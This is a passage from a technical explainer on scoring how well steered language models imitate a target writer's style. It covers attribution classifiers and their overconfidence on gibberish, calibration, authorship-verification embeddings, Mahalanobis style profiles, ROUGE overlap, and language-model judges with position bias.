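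| ActAdd | 0.27 / 0.22 / 0.12 | 0.32 / 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.55 / 0.36 / 0.28 |
| ReFT | 0.31 / 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.34 / 0.27 | 0.53 / 0.38 / 0.26 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.39 / 0.27 / 0.19 | 0.46 / 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.59 / 0.31 / 0.27 |

(The zero-shot row shouldn't strictly have any flips, since it is the baseline. Its 0.04 to 0.05 may come from translations that already carried the target's label.)

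Every method moved the translations toward the target, but none reached it. The classifiers label about 86% of held-out texts correctly, while the best P in the table is 0.38 and the best P FLIP is 0.29. Mean probability and accuracy are different quantities, but that difference doesn't explain a gap this wide.

Like the sparse autoencoder, the written description made Llama's output more human without favouring the right translator. The imbalance was larger with the description, as the target translator got only 0.23 of an H of 0.56. On Gemma 2 2B, the sparse autoencoder did better, with 0.27 out of 0.39.

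The table doesn't establish a ranking of the better methods. On Llama, ReFT has the highest P but the lowest P FLIP of the three steering methods. The test sets contain 830 paragraphs, so a flip rate near 0.28 has a standard error of roughly 0.016, and many of the gaps are no bigger than that. The clearest advantage of the sparse autoencoder is speed. Putting 20 examples in the prompt slowed Gemma 2 9B from 25.7 to 16.8 tokens per second, while steering slowed it only to 25.1. Quality also held steady, as far as COMET, a model that rates translations, could measure.

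Scalena and colleagues chose which layer of the Gemma models to steer by checking where activations best predicted the classifier's labels. The same classifier then scored the steered outputs, so this choice favours the steering.

Averages over several targets can also hide that a model produces much the same thing every time. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) steered feedback on student code toward six levels of thinking, from "Remember" to "Create", and had language models label the results. One variant hit the "Evaluate" target 80.2% of the time and the "Remember" target 1.6% of the time. The base model already leaned strongly toward "Evaluate", and this variant rarely moved away from it. Its average over the six levels was 18.3%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing. Testing only the "Evaluate" target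 would have made the steering look very successful. With two translators, the equivalent check is to steer toward each in turn and see whether the labels change to match.

### Why nonsense scored as human

Scalena and colleagues also varied the steering strength, α, on Gemma 2 2B. Their method scored about the same as 20-shot prompting up to α = 3 and generally did better beyond that. They settled on α = 5. Translation quality fell once α reached 10. When they raised α to 150, H approached 100% for some languages, but the text was mostly gibberish. The classifier labelled one translation at that strength, of a remark about bail, as the first translator's, although it contains "callers" several times and ends by repeating "goodness".

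This happens because the classifier chooses from a closed set of classes. Wang and colleagues define closed-set attribution as picking, for a text t, the author a with the highest P(a | t) from a finite list. The probabilities add up to 1 and the list has no entry for "none of these", so the classifier divides all the probability among the listed classes even when the text belongs to none of them.

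The arithmetic makes this plain. Before it gives probabilities, the classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to each logit and divides by the total:

p(class) = e^(logit of the class) / (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

If the logits are 0 for machine, 2 for the first translator and 1 for the second, their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. The probabilities are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and H is 0.91. The calculation doesn't measure whether the text is readable. It also doesn't measure how strongly the text resembles any class, because only the differences between logits matter. Logits of −10, −8 and −9 also give 0.91, though they might come from a text that fits all three classes very poorly.

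H is also biased because two of the three classes are human. If the classifier gives all three classes equal logits, H is 0.67 and P is 0.33. That H is higher than any in the table above, and only three of the eighteen values of P exceed 0.33. A steering method could therefore raise both measures a lot by making the output harder to recognise as machine text, without making it more like any person's writing.

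Equal logits can't bring H close to 1, however. That takes a confident classifier, and classifiers are often confident about texts unlike anything in their training data. The final layer is linear, so a text whose internal representation lies far out in some direction can produce very large differences between logits. Tripling the logits in the example to 0, 6 and 3 raises H from 0.91 to 0.998. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the exponential can turn small additions to the logits into large changes in the output, so unfamiliar inputs seldom get an even spread of probabilities. In *GIM* (2020), a small classifier that had learned three groups of points assigned points from a fourth group to one of the three with high confidence.

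Scalena and colleagues trained their classifiers only on careful human prose and fluent machine prose, so the training didn't determine how they would label a string of repeated words. For some books, the classifiers seem to have labeled anything unlike the model's usual fluent output as human, but for others they didn't. They labeled Gemma 2 2B's broken translation of a poem from *Dream of the Red Chamber* at α = 150 as machine, along with a broken *Pinocchio* paragraph from Gemma 2 9B at α = 50.

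In their preprint, Scalena and colleagues wrote that the high scores came from the steering optimising toward what the classifier prefers. In the published paper, they instead take the scores as a sign that the features they found correspond to human-like constructions, because turning those features up makes the classifier more confident that a human wrote the text. The preprint's interpretation is easier to defend. The later one holds only if the classifier's confidence tracks human-likeness in text far from its training data, and the gibberish with a "machine" label suggests that it doesn't.

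A mistranslation in passable English is more worrying than gibberish because it is harder to notice. In a German passage from *Beware of Pity*, the speaker tells a lieutenant to do whatever he prefers and not to stand on ceremony. At α = 50, the translation became, roughly, that the speaker didn't want a ceremony for this one and that it wasn't important. The classifier attributed this to the second translator. The classifier's input doesn't include the German, so only a separate check of the content could have caught the error.

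### Calibration

H and P are averages of the classifier's probabilities, so they depend on how well it is calibrated. When a calibrated classifier gives a class a probability of 0.8, that class is correct about 80% of the time. Most classifiers need correction to get near this, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* found that softmax probabilities correspond poorly to real confidence.

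Miscalibration can change H without changing any labels. Suppose two classifiers both label three of ten outputs human and seven machine. If one always gives probabilities of 0 or 1, H is 0.30. If the other gives the human class a probability of 0.7 for outputs it labels human and 0.3 for the rest, H is 0.42. Scalena and colleagues averaged over classifiers for seven books, and those classifiers may not be equally confident. P FLIP isn't affected because it uses only the labels.

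Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides all logits by a number T chosen so that the probabilities match the actual success rates on held-out text. With T = 2, the logits 0, 2 and 1 become 0, 1 and 0.5, and H falls from 0.91 to 0.81. This makes scores from different classifiers easier to compare, but it doesn't help with gibberish, because the evaluator picks T using genuine text and H for these logits never drops below 0.67, however large T is.

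### How many exemplars a classifier needs

There is no general minimum number of examples, because the number needed depends on how different the classes are, as the Japanese and Chinese books show. But scoring can take far more text than steering. Scalena and colleagues steered with 20 paragraphs and trained each classifier on about 830 per class. Paragraphs used for steering also weren't available to train the classifier, so they tried steering with more examples only on the Russian and French books, the two longest. The shorter books would have had too few paragraphs left for the classifier.

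The evaluator also needs enough held-out exemplars to measure the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that is right 74% of the time will classify ten out of ten held-out texts correctly about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, a score of twenty out of twenty only rules out accuracies below about 86%. If a publisher has twenty pages, holding out ten leaves only ten for training and gives a very rough check. Cross-validation helps a little. The evaluator trains on four fifths of the pages, tests on the other fifth, and rotates until every page has been in the test set once.

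Popp and colleagues avoid most of the problem by first training their encoder (the part that turns an abstract into numbers) to tell many other authors apart. They can then add a new author by storing three of that author's abstracts, with no further training. Applying this method to a translator would require an encoder trained on many translators. The resulting classifier is weaker, and it recognised only 53.2% of the real abstracts even for authors the encoder had been trained on.

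### Letting a text belong to no class

The simplest remedy for the closed set is a reject option. The evaluator refuses to score any text whose highest class probability falls below a threshold, chosen so that nearly all held-out exemplars pass. In the worked example the highest probability is 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject the text. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* found that correctly classified inputs tend to get higher top probabilities than misclassified or unfamiliar ones, which suggests that a reject option helps. But the separation is imperfect. In one test in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), a familiar input got a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one 84% of the time. The same paper cites several cases in which researchers deliberately built unfamiliar inputs that got high confidence.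 Raising α for as long as the classifier's score improves can produce similar inputs by accident.

Much of that evidence comes from images. For gibberish in text, a cruder filter may work better because it doesn't use the classifier. While searching for the right steering strength, Tran and colleagues automatically reject any output whose ending repeats the text just before it, and any output that runs to the length limit with little sign of stopping. The first rule would catch the translation that ends in "goodness goodness goodness", but neither rule would catch the German passage.

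Another remedy is to add degraded negatives to the classifier's training data, as broken texts with their own class. Suppose a fourth class, "broken", gets a logit of 6 on the text from the worked example. The sum of the exponentials rises from 11 to about 415, and H falls from 0.91 to 0.02. Scalena and colleagues suggest using their nonsense outputs to improve the classifiers but leave it to future work, so nobody has yet shown in their setting that it helps. If the broken texts are all steered outputs, the classifier may learn to label anything steered "broken", including good imitations. Using scrambled or cut-off versions of the exemplars would avoid this, but the classifier might then miss kinds of damage that only steering produces.

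A one-class model learns only the region the exemplars occupy and rejects everything outside it, so it needs no examples of other classes. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the first translator's paragraphs averaged (4, 1), the second translator's (4, −1) and the machine's (0, 0). The scorer fitted against machine text gives a broken text at (40, 10) ten times the first translator's score. A one-class model that accepts anything within 3 units of (4, 1) rejects the broken text, which is about 37 units away, and the machine text, which is 4.1 units away. But it accepts the second translator's text, which is only 2 units away, because its training examples don't show which differences matter.

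The closed-set classifier separates the translators but can't reject gibberish, so it is more useful alongside the one-class model. The one-class model tests whether a text is close enough to real prose to score, and the classifier identifies whose prose it resembles. *GIM* combines the two ideas in one model, which gives each prediction a confidence score that can flag data from outside the training classes. It reports about the same accuracy as ordinary classifiers, but it does not study style. Scalena and colleagues, Popp and colleagues and the two studies of novelists all scored style with closed sets, so how well a one-class model would work on steered prose is still unknown.

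## Authorship and style-similarity models

Popp and colleagues' encoder belongs to a family of scorers that learn from many other writers which habits a person tends to carry from one text to the next. An evaluator can therefore apply these scorers to a new author with only a few examples of their writing.

Authorship and style-similarity models come from authorship identification, the study of who wrote a text. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, reports that with a few thousand words per author, older methods could pick the right writer out of 50 more than 90% of the time. One system ranked the right blogger first among 100,000 in about one case in five. In the survey, which now covers work up to September 2026, Wang also asks whether these models recognise the author or only the circumstances in which the author wrote. The same doubt applies when researchers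 use them to score steered text.

### Same writer or not

Authorship attribution picks the author of a text from a list of candidates, so it has the same closed-set weakness as the classifiers above. Authorship verification takes two texts and predicts whether the same person wrote both. An evaluator can use it to compare each steered output with a held-out exemplar, without a list of candidates.

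Many verifiers work through a style embedding, the kind of numerical representation in which Patel and colleagues measured "Away" and "Towards". The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If an exemplar has the embedding (3, 4) and an output has (4, 3), their dot product is 24 and each vector has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. An output at (4, −3) has a cosine similarity of 0 with the exemplar.

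A cosine has no natural passing threshold, and different embeddings spread their scores differently, so the same score can be low on one and high on another. Tran and colleagues rescaled the cosine to (1 + cos)/2, so that unrelated directions score 0.5, and applied three embeddings to the same rewritten Reddit posts. Except for plain prompting, which copied the exemplars, every method scored between 0.63 and 0.67 on the LUAR embedding and between 0.83 and 0.89 on StyleDistance.

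The pass mark has to come from genuine text. The impostors method, which Wang's survey describes, compares an output with the target's exemplars and with texts by other people, and accepts it only if it is closer to the target's. Suppose a steered page of *Pinocchio* has a cosine of 0.62 with the first translator's exemplars. The page passes if nine other translators score between 0.40 and 0.55 with it, but if three of them score above 0.62, it probably resembles translated fiction in general. Translators of other novels could score lower merely because their subject matter differs, so the second translator's version of the same page is a much stricter test.

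### Taking the subject out of the training pairs

These models can go by topic too, since people tend to write about the same things again and again. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to prevent this through the choice of training examples. Each example has three Reddit posts: A₁ and A₂ by one author, and B by someone else. Training lowers the quantity

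max(0, d(A₁, A₂) − d(A₁, B) + 0.5)

where d is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine. If A₂ is 0.4 from A₁ and B is 0.6 from it, the result is 0.3, and training keeps adjusting the model until B is at least 0.5 further away than A₂.

Wegmann and colleagues varied only where B came from. In three versions, they took it from anywhere on Reddit, from the same subreddit (a forum on one theme) as A₁, or from the same conversation as A₁. When B comes from the same conversation, subject matter no longer helps the model separate it from A₁, so the model has to rely on other differences.

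They trained each version on 210,000 such triplets and tested it on pairs of posts by authors absent from the training data. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a random different-author pair. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Source of B in training | Tested on random pairs | Tested on pairs from one subreddit | Tested on pairs from one conversation |
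|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on Reddit | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same subreddit | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| No such training | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The model trained with no control over subject scores highest on random pairs, but it loses most of its advantage over guessing when the two authors are in the same conversation. The model trained on conversations is less accurate on random pairs, but its accuracy barely changes on same-conversation pairs, so what it learned is much less tied to subject.

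That kind of training leaves two problems, though. First, an AUC of 0.69 means that the model ranks about three in ten comparisons the wrong way round, so a verdict on one short text is weak evidence. Wang's survey notes that combining an author's texts into one profile can partly make up for short texts. Second, a conversation is only a proxy for a subject, since two people in a thread about relationships may still write about different things.

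*StyleDistance* (2024) trains its embedding on near-exact paraphrases, written by a language model, that differ in a chosen feature of style. This holds the content more nearly fixed and so reduces leakage from it, but the training covers only the differences that somebody thought to list. Wang warns that showing an embedding can separate formal from informal writing does not show that it can identify authors, and the reverse is also true. A publisher whose target is one translator needs an embedding that has been shown to identify authors.

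Authorship research has repeatedly confused subject matter with style. Among the cases in Wang's survey, the score of a classifier based on three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6% when the experimenters swapped the subject areas used for training and testing. Twelve verification methods all did little better than guessing when the two texts had different subjects. On a benchmark labelled "cross-topic", a model that used only content words reached an AUC of 0.95, so subject matter still helped predict authorship.

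Genre can confound these methods in the same way. Wang reports Grieve's argument that they detect differences in register, the way people write for a particular situation, rather than a style unique to each author. Grieve's example is two columnists at the same newspaper whose writing differs mainly because they use slightly different registers. If he is right, a score built on the exemplars from *Pinocchio* may reflect how the first translator writes for children.

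### Style embeddings on steered text

Tran and colleagues scored their steering method with three style embeddings, and the results show two ways in which such scores go wrong.

One problem with similarity scores is that copying the exemplars raises them, and one study's plain-prompting scores were discounted for this reason. With Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit posts, the copied outputs scored 0.85 on LUAR and the steered outputs scored 0.66, although the copied outputs were 23 times as long as the texts they were meant to rewrite. The score is based on how close the output's embedding is to those of the exemplars, and a copy of an exemplar is as similar to it as a text can be. Evaluators therefore need to measure overlap with the exemplars alongside every similarity score.

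An embedding can also give higher scores to a method that used a related embedding to produce its output. Tran and colleagues compared their steering method, applied to Qwen3 4B, with TinyStyler, a small model trained to write in the style that an embedding encodes. On Reddit posts, TinyStyler scored 0.79 on the StyleCAV embedding and steering scored 0.68. Steering was slightly ahead on LUAR and slightly behind on StyleDistance. TinyStyler's embeddings come from the same kind of training as StyleCAV, which may explain the gap on StyleCAV. Its outputs were also 4.4 times as long as the originals, and longer texts give an embedding more to match.

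Human readers disagreed with StyleCAV. Asked which rewrite better matched the target's writing, they chose the steered one in 114 of the 185 judgments that weren't ties. The study used 70 of the shortest texts, so it may not hold for long ones. Still, with three embeddings that pick different winners, an evaluator who reports only one of them can choose the result. (*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) compares style embeddings with language-model judges, which have problems of their own.)

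A higher cosine score is evidence that one output is closer to the target than another, provided the two have similar length and content and neither copies the exemplars. Judging whether an output reached the target also requires comparing its score with those of held-out exemplars.

### A profile of measured habits

An embedding doesn't reveal which habits produced its score. The alternative is to count things: average sentence length, commas per hundred words, the share of words that are pronouns. An author's profile then consists of the average of each count over the exemplars, μ, and a table Σ of how the counts vary and move together, called the covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text with counts x is

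D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If the counts are unrelated, this amounts to measuring each difference in units of the author's variation. Suppose the author averages 20 words per sentence with a standard deviation of 5, and 2 semicolons per page with a standard deviation of 0.5. A text with 30 words per sentence and 2 semicolons per page is at a distance of 2. A text with 20 words per sentence and 4 semicolons per page is at a distance of 4, because the author's semicolon count varies much less.

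The matrix also accounts for habits that go together. Suppose that sentence length and comma count have a correlation of 0.8 in the exemplars. A text one standard deviation above average on both is at distance 1.05. A text one standard deviation above on sentence length and one below on comma count is at distance 3.16, although each feature on its own is equally unusual in both texts. This makes it possible to detect a steered model that lengthens its sentences without adding the commas this author would use.

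The formula's weakness is that it needs more exemplars than counts, because otherwise Σ has no inverse. Twenty pages therefore allow at most 19 counts, and far fewer for good estimates. An evaluator with more counts than that has to simplify Σ, for example by ignoring the correlations, and so loses the protection they give.

A small distance supports the claim that an output is typical of the author in the features counted. A translator's choice of "plays funny tricks" over "makes extraordinary changes" might not affect any of those features. The distance also describes only one text at a time, so comparing a whole set of outputs with a set of exemplars requires other methods.

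### Four scorers on the same imitations

Few studies apply several scorers to the same outputs. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) did so in *Catch Me If You Can?* with 400 authors in four genres: 50 news journalists, 150 writers of company emails, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. They prompted models with examples instead of steering them, but the scorers would work the same way on steered text.

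They split each author's texts in half and had GPT-4.1 summarise every text in the second half. A model then received the summary, an approximate length and five random texts from the first half, and wrote a new text in the author's manner. As a baseline, four of the six models also wrote from the summary alone. Each model produced more than 40,000 texts, which went to four scorers:

- Attribution models, trained on the first halves, listed the five most likely authors. An imitation succeeded if the target was among them.
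- Verification models compared the imitation with the real text behind the summary.
- A Mahalanobis profile of each author, built from word categories and counts of surface features, tested whether the imitation was closer to its target than to other authors.
- GPTZero, a commercial detector, judged whether a person or a machine had written it.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues first checked all four on human text. The table shows percentages, with the human-text results in brackets after the results for imitations with five examples. The imitation figures come from a follow-up on a subset of the texts and are averaged over three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick).

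| Genre | Verification | Attribution, top five | Style profile | Labelled human by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96.4 (89.2) | 89.7 (94.9) | 60.1 (69.1) | 8.5 (100) |
| Emails | 95.4 (88.9) | 69.3 (79.8) | 72.1 (79.4) | 36.8 (99.2) |
| Reddit | 68.1 (87.7) | 35.4 (89.7) | 71.8 (73.8) | 10.9 (100) |
| Blogs | 19.4 (91.4) | 43.9 (95.5) | 82.7 (81.9) | 9.0 (99.5) |

Every scorer did well on human text, but their results on the imitations conflict. The verification models give imitations of journalists very high scores and imitations of bloggers low ones. The style profile ranks the genres in almost the opposite order, and by its measure the blog imitations match their targets as often as the bloggers' own texts do.

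The high figures on news mostly reflect topic. Even when the models saw no examples of the journalist's writing, the right journalist ranked in the top five 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Journalists have beats, so a summary of a story about one company's earnings narrows the candidates to the few people who cover it. Topic affects verification even more, because verification compares an imitation with the article that was summarized. It accepted 93% to 94% of the news texts that the models wrote without examples.

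Popp and colleagues' remedy, which places a score between a topic-only baseline and the score of real text, also helps here. With five examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 88% to 92% on news attribution and from 29% to 60% on emails. In both genres the examples closed about 60% of the gap to the human score, even though the news score was much higher. On blogs they closed about a third.

In this design, a verifier that accepted everything would also score 100%, because each imitation is supposed to match its real text. The human test doesn't have this problem, because it mixes same-author and different-author pairs. An evaluator can fix it for imitations by also pairing each one with texts by other authors on the same subject and counting how many of those pairs the verifier accepts.

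The low figure for blogs is harder to explain. Content can't fully explain it, since the imitations have the same content as the real posts and still fail. Wang, Tripto and colleagues conclude that models lose the nuance of informal writing. Another possible explanation is that the verifier was trained only on human bloggers and rejects polished machine prose, whoever it imitates. The score would then partly measure how machine-like the text is.

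The style profile's 82.7% is a weaker result than it looks. The paper defines the figure as how often a text is closer to its own author's profile than to other authors' profiles. The wording suggests that each comparison involves one other author at a time, in which case guessing would score 50%. An imitation can then be closer to this blogger than to most others and still be easy to tell from the blogger's own posts, so the profile and verifier results may both be correct. Some of the profile's word categories also concern subject matter, such as work or religion, so topic can affect the score too.

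GPTZero labelled 0.08% of GPT-4o's news imitations as human, although the verifier accepted 95% of them. For Gemma 3 27B, GPTZero labelled 31% as human, and Wang, Tripto and colleagues suspect that the detector is tuned to GPT models. The "machine" labels are correct because models wrote all these texts, but a text can be recognizably machine-written and still have much of the author's style. Detection is therefore useful for checking whether outputs pass as human, but not for identifying which human they resemble.

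Changing the prompt also moved the scores in opposite directions. When the researchers chose examples of about the same length as the text to be written, the share of Reddit imitations that passed GPTZero rose from 11% to 52%, while the share that matched the style profile fell from 72% to 57%. Verification results hardly changed. Tuning the prompt on one of these scores would have produced a different prompt from tuning it on another.

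All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates probably don't describe current ones. The study also has no large-scale human evaluation to show which scorer was right. The disagreements are still useful because they come from differences in what the scorers measure, which would remain even with a better imitator.

### Word overlap with the person's real text

If the author's own text for the same prompt exists, an evaluator can simply count the words that the output shares with it. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes

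2 × (length of the sequence) / (words in the output + words in the real text)

METEOR is similar but also gives credit for related word forms and synonyms.

If the real text is the first translator's "The sea plays funny tricks", an output that reads "What jokes the sea likes playing" is arguably a fair imitation. It shares only "the sea" with the real text, so its word-overlap score is 4/11, or 0.36. The second translator's "The sea makes extraordinary changes" shares the same two words but is one word shorter, so it scores 0.40, higher than the imitation even though it comes from the wrong translator.

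Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, used only these two measures for their main results. They steered Llama 2 7B toward each user by plain subtraction. The contrast set was generic texts that GPT-3.5 wrote for the same prompts. ROUGE-L rose on all six tasks, from 0.109 to 0.137 for titles of scholarly papers but only from 0.2056 to 0.2060 for abstracts.

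One user writes headlines with a colon followed by phrases like "Tips for". The steered model produced "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents", while the user's real headline was "Social Media Gone Awry: Tips for Teens to Stay Safe". The shared habit is easy to see, but the only words the headlines share in the same order are "tips" and "for", so ROUGE-L gives 0.2. The usual implementations also drop punctuation, so the colon doesn't affect the score.

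Wang, Tripto and colleagues instead used ROUGE and METEOR to confirm that their imitations had kept the content of the summary. Both uses are reasonable because either better style or better content can raise overlap, but the score alone can't distinguish them. Steering can cause either, because the vector may carry subject matter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their subtraction may not fully separate style from content. In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the topics in a user's history and found that such vectors degraded more than ones built from sparse-autoencoder features.

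Chen and colleagues also reported ROUGE, but added ratings from GPT-5 because they regard ROUGE as mainly a measure of lexical and structural overlap. On one of their tasks, adding a user's retrieved past texts to the prompt lowered ROUGE-L from 0.131 to 0.113, below the score of a model given no information about the user. GPT-5 rated the same outputs as more personal, at 1.29 against 1.12.

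## Language-model judges shown reference examples

An evaluator can also give a language model some exemplars and an output and ask whether the same person could have written them. This requires no training on the target, so a few pages are enough to start, and the model can give reasons that a reader can check. The judge's accuracy depends on the model, the number of exemplars and how the evaluator asks the question.

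### How the judge works

Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, built a judge of this kind to score TICL, a method that imitates an author through prompting. They tested the judge on real authors before using it. In TICL, the model writes a text and explains how it differs from the author's real one, and its next prompt includes the failed attempt and the explanation. TICL doesn't change the model's activations, but the judge reads only finished text, so it would work the same way on steered outputs.

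Each request to the judge contains:

- five texts by the author, as reference examples
- two candidate texts for the same writing task, labelled A and B
- a question about which candidate the author is more likely to have written, going by style and not by content
- a form with space for a short explanation on each of eight aspects of style, another on odd or incoherent text, and finally the answer, A or B

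The judge writes its explanations before its answer because explanations written afterwards could not influence the answer. The experimenter randomises which candidate is labelled A. The win rate is the share of many paired comparisons in which the judge picks the method's output.

### Accuracy on texts by known authors

Cho and colleagues first had the judge compare pairs of genuine texts, one by the right author and one by somebody else, so guessing would be right half the time. The texts were students' emails and essays on controversial topics, and journalists' news articles. Both student texts in a pair answered the same question, so the subject didn't reveal the author. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each scorer picked the right author.

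| Scorer | Exemplars shown | Student texts | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o picks A or B, no explanation | 1 | 76.1 | – |
| GPT-4o explains, then picks A or B | 1 | 78.1 | – |
| GPT-4o explains, then picks A or B | 3 | 82.6 | – |
| GPT-4o explains, then picks A or B | 5 | 89.5 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini explains, then picks A or B | 5 | 68.2 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o rates each text from 1 to 5 | 5 | 55.0 | 20.0 |
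| Wegmann and colleagues' style embedding | 5 | 78.5 | 63.6 |
| Three human annotators | 5 | 85.4 | – |

Going from one exemplar to five roughly halved the judge's errors on student texts. Asking for an explanation added only 2 points, which is within the uncertainty Cho and colleagues report. The embedding gained less from extra exemplars and hardly improved after the third.

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini tripled the errors on student texts and raised them by about 70% on news, so a validation applies only to the judge tested. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. The human annotators judged only 100 student comparisons, so their 4-point deficit could be due to chance. Cho and colleagues didn't ask them to judge the news articles, which were much longer and would have overwhelmed them.

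For the ratings, the judge saw one candidate at a time and scored its similarity to the exemplars. Cho and colleagues attribute the low accuracy mainly to ties, which counted as failures, but ties can't explain all of it. Even if every failure were a tie and a coin toss settled each one, accuracy would be 77.5% (55 + 45/2) on student texts and 60% (20 + 80/2) on news. Both are still far below what the same model achieved when it saw the two candidates together.

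This is inconvenient because a rating would measure how close a single output is to the target, whereas a pairwise comparison only identifies the closer of two texts, even if both are poor.

The news figures also show that the judge relied on subject matter. No two journalists had written for the same task, so Cho and colleagues chose the wrong candidate by finding the article by another journalist whose distinctive vocabulary overlapped most with that of one of the exemplars. The judge was right 80.5% of the time with this matching and 90.1% without it. The 90.1% covers only 20 of the 40 journalists, but accuracy with matching on those 20 was 79.1%, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the drop. For one journalist, accuracy fell from 96% without matching to 68% with it. The prompt told the judge to ignore content, but evidently this was not enough. Some of the drop may instead occur because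 journalists who cover the same beat write alike. Someone judging a steered *Pinocchio* can avoid differences in subject matter by using two translations of the same paragraph as the candidates.

### Winning against the real author

Cho and colleagues then scored the imitations, but only for the ten authors in each collection whom the judge had identified most reliably. The judge was about 97% accurate on these authors in both collections. Its accuracy averaged 81.6% on the other nine students and 75.0% on the other thirty journalists. Cho and colleagues suspect the authors they left out write less consistently.

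Leaving them out makes each verdict more trustworthy, but the results then describe only writers with recognisable habits, who may also be the easiest to imitate. The 97% is probably a little high, because some authors will have made the top ten by luck. A publisher can't make the same selection, so if the judge recognises its translator only 75% of the time, the evaluator has to work with that accuracy.

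The judge compared the imitations with two alternatives. One was the output of DITTO, an earlier method that fine-tunes a small model, Mistral 7B, on the author's texts. The other was the text the author actually wrote for the same task. The table shows how often the judge picked the imitation.

| Imitator | Against DITTO, student texts / news | Against the author, student texts / news |
|---|---|---|
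| Claude 3 Sonnet, no examples | 12.0 / 54.0 | 0.5 / 10.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, examples in the prompt | 74.0 / 86.5 | 43.5 / 53.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5 / 91.5 | 54.5 / 57.0 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 9.0 / 21.0 | 2.5 / 6.0 |
| GPT-4o, examples in the prompt | 42.5 / 76.5 | 21.0 / 25.5 |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0 / 82.5 | 31.0 / 28.0 |

How much a win rate shows depends on the opponent. On news articles, Claude beat DITTO more than half the time when it had seen only the article's opening sentence from the journalist, so beating DITTO there is weak evidence of imitation. For steered text, beating the second translator's version of the same paragraph is stronger evidence than beating the unsteered model.

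The comparison with the real author is the most demanding. Cho and colleagues take a win rate of 50% or more to mean that their judge can't tell the imitations from the author's texts, and Claude with TICL scored 54.5% and 57.0% in the two collections. But a perfect imitator would score 50%, because its texts would be as typical of the author as the author's own. A higher score, if it isn't luck, means that the judge finds the imitations more typical of the author than the author's own texts.

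An imitator can achieve this by exaggerating. Suppose a student puts a rhetorical question in half of her essays and the imitator puts one in every essay. The judge picks whichever candidate has one, and chooses at random when both do. The imitation then wins whenever the real essay lacks the question and half the time otherwise, for a win rate of 75%. If 27% of the imitations also contain a slip that makes the judge reject them, the win rate falls to 0.73 × 75%, or about 55%. That is nearly Claude's score on student texts, even though this imitator overuses a habit and makes slips the judge can detect.

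Other explanations are possible. The judge is prompted to mark down odd text or formatting that the examples lack, so it could penalise a real student's one-off typing error. Cho and colleagues also suspect that some of the news articles were in Claude's training data, so they base most of their analysis on the student texts.

The margins are also small. Each win rate comes from about 150 distinct pairs (five imitations of each of three real texts by each of ten authors). If those pairs were independent coin tosses, a result at least as far from 50% as 57.0% would occur about one time in ten, and one at least as far as 54.5% more than one time in four. The news results for individual journalists ranged from 40% to 80%, about the spread that chance would produce with so few pairs each.

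An evaluator can test for exaggeration by counting how often the habits listed in the judge's explanations appear in the author's essays and in the imitations. If half of the author's essays contain rhetorical questions but all of the imitations do, the imitator is overdoing it. The evaluator can also have the judge compare the imitation and the author's real text, separately, with the same third text by another author on the same subject. If the judge picks the imitation over the third text more often than it picks the real text, the imitation is probably a caricature.

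### Position and family preferences

Language-model judges can favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt. Randomising the order stops this from helping one method over another, but it doesn't remove the error. Suppose a judge compares the texts in half of its verdicts and answers "A" in the rest. If it picks the imitation in 20% of the verdicts where it compares them, the measured win rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50%, or 35%. If each pair appeared in both orders, a judge that always answered "A" would give every imitation a win rate of exactly 50%, which is also the score of a perfect imitation.

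Cho and colleagues showed their judge each imitation and real text in both orders. The judge was about 97% accurate on genuine texts, which suggests that order mattered little when the candidates were easy to tell apart. Order could matter more with a good imitation, where the judge has fewer differences to detect.

To detect position bias, the evaluator must compare the two verdicts on each pair. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five open models judge every item in both orders under three sets of instructions, and the experimenters record both the model's answer and the probability it assigns to each possible answer. The probabilities show how much the order affects the judgment, while the answers alone show only whether the verdict flipped. For example, if a judge gives a steered text a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.6 and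 the 0.4 difference is due to position.

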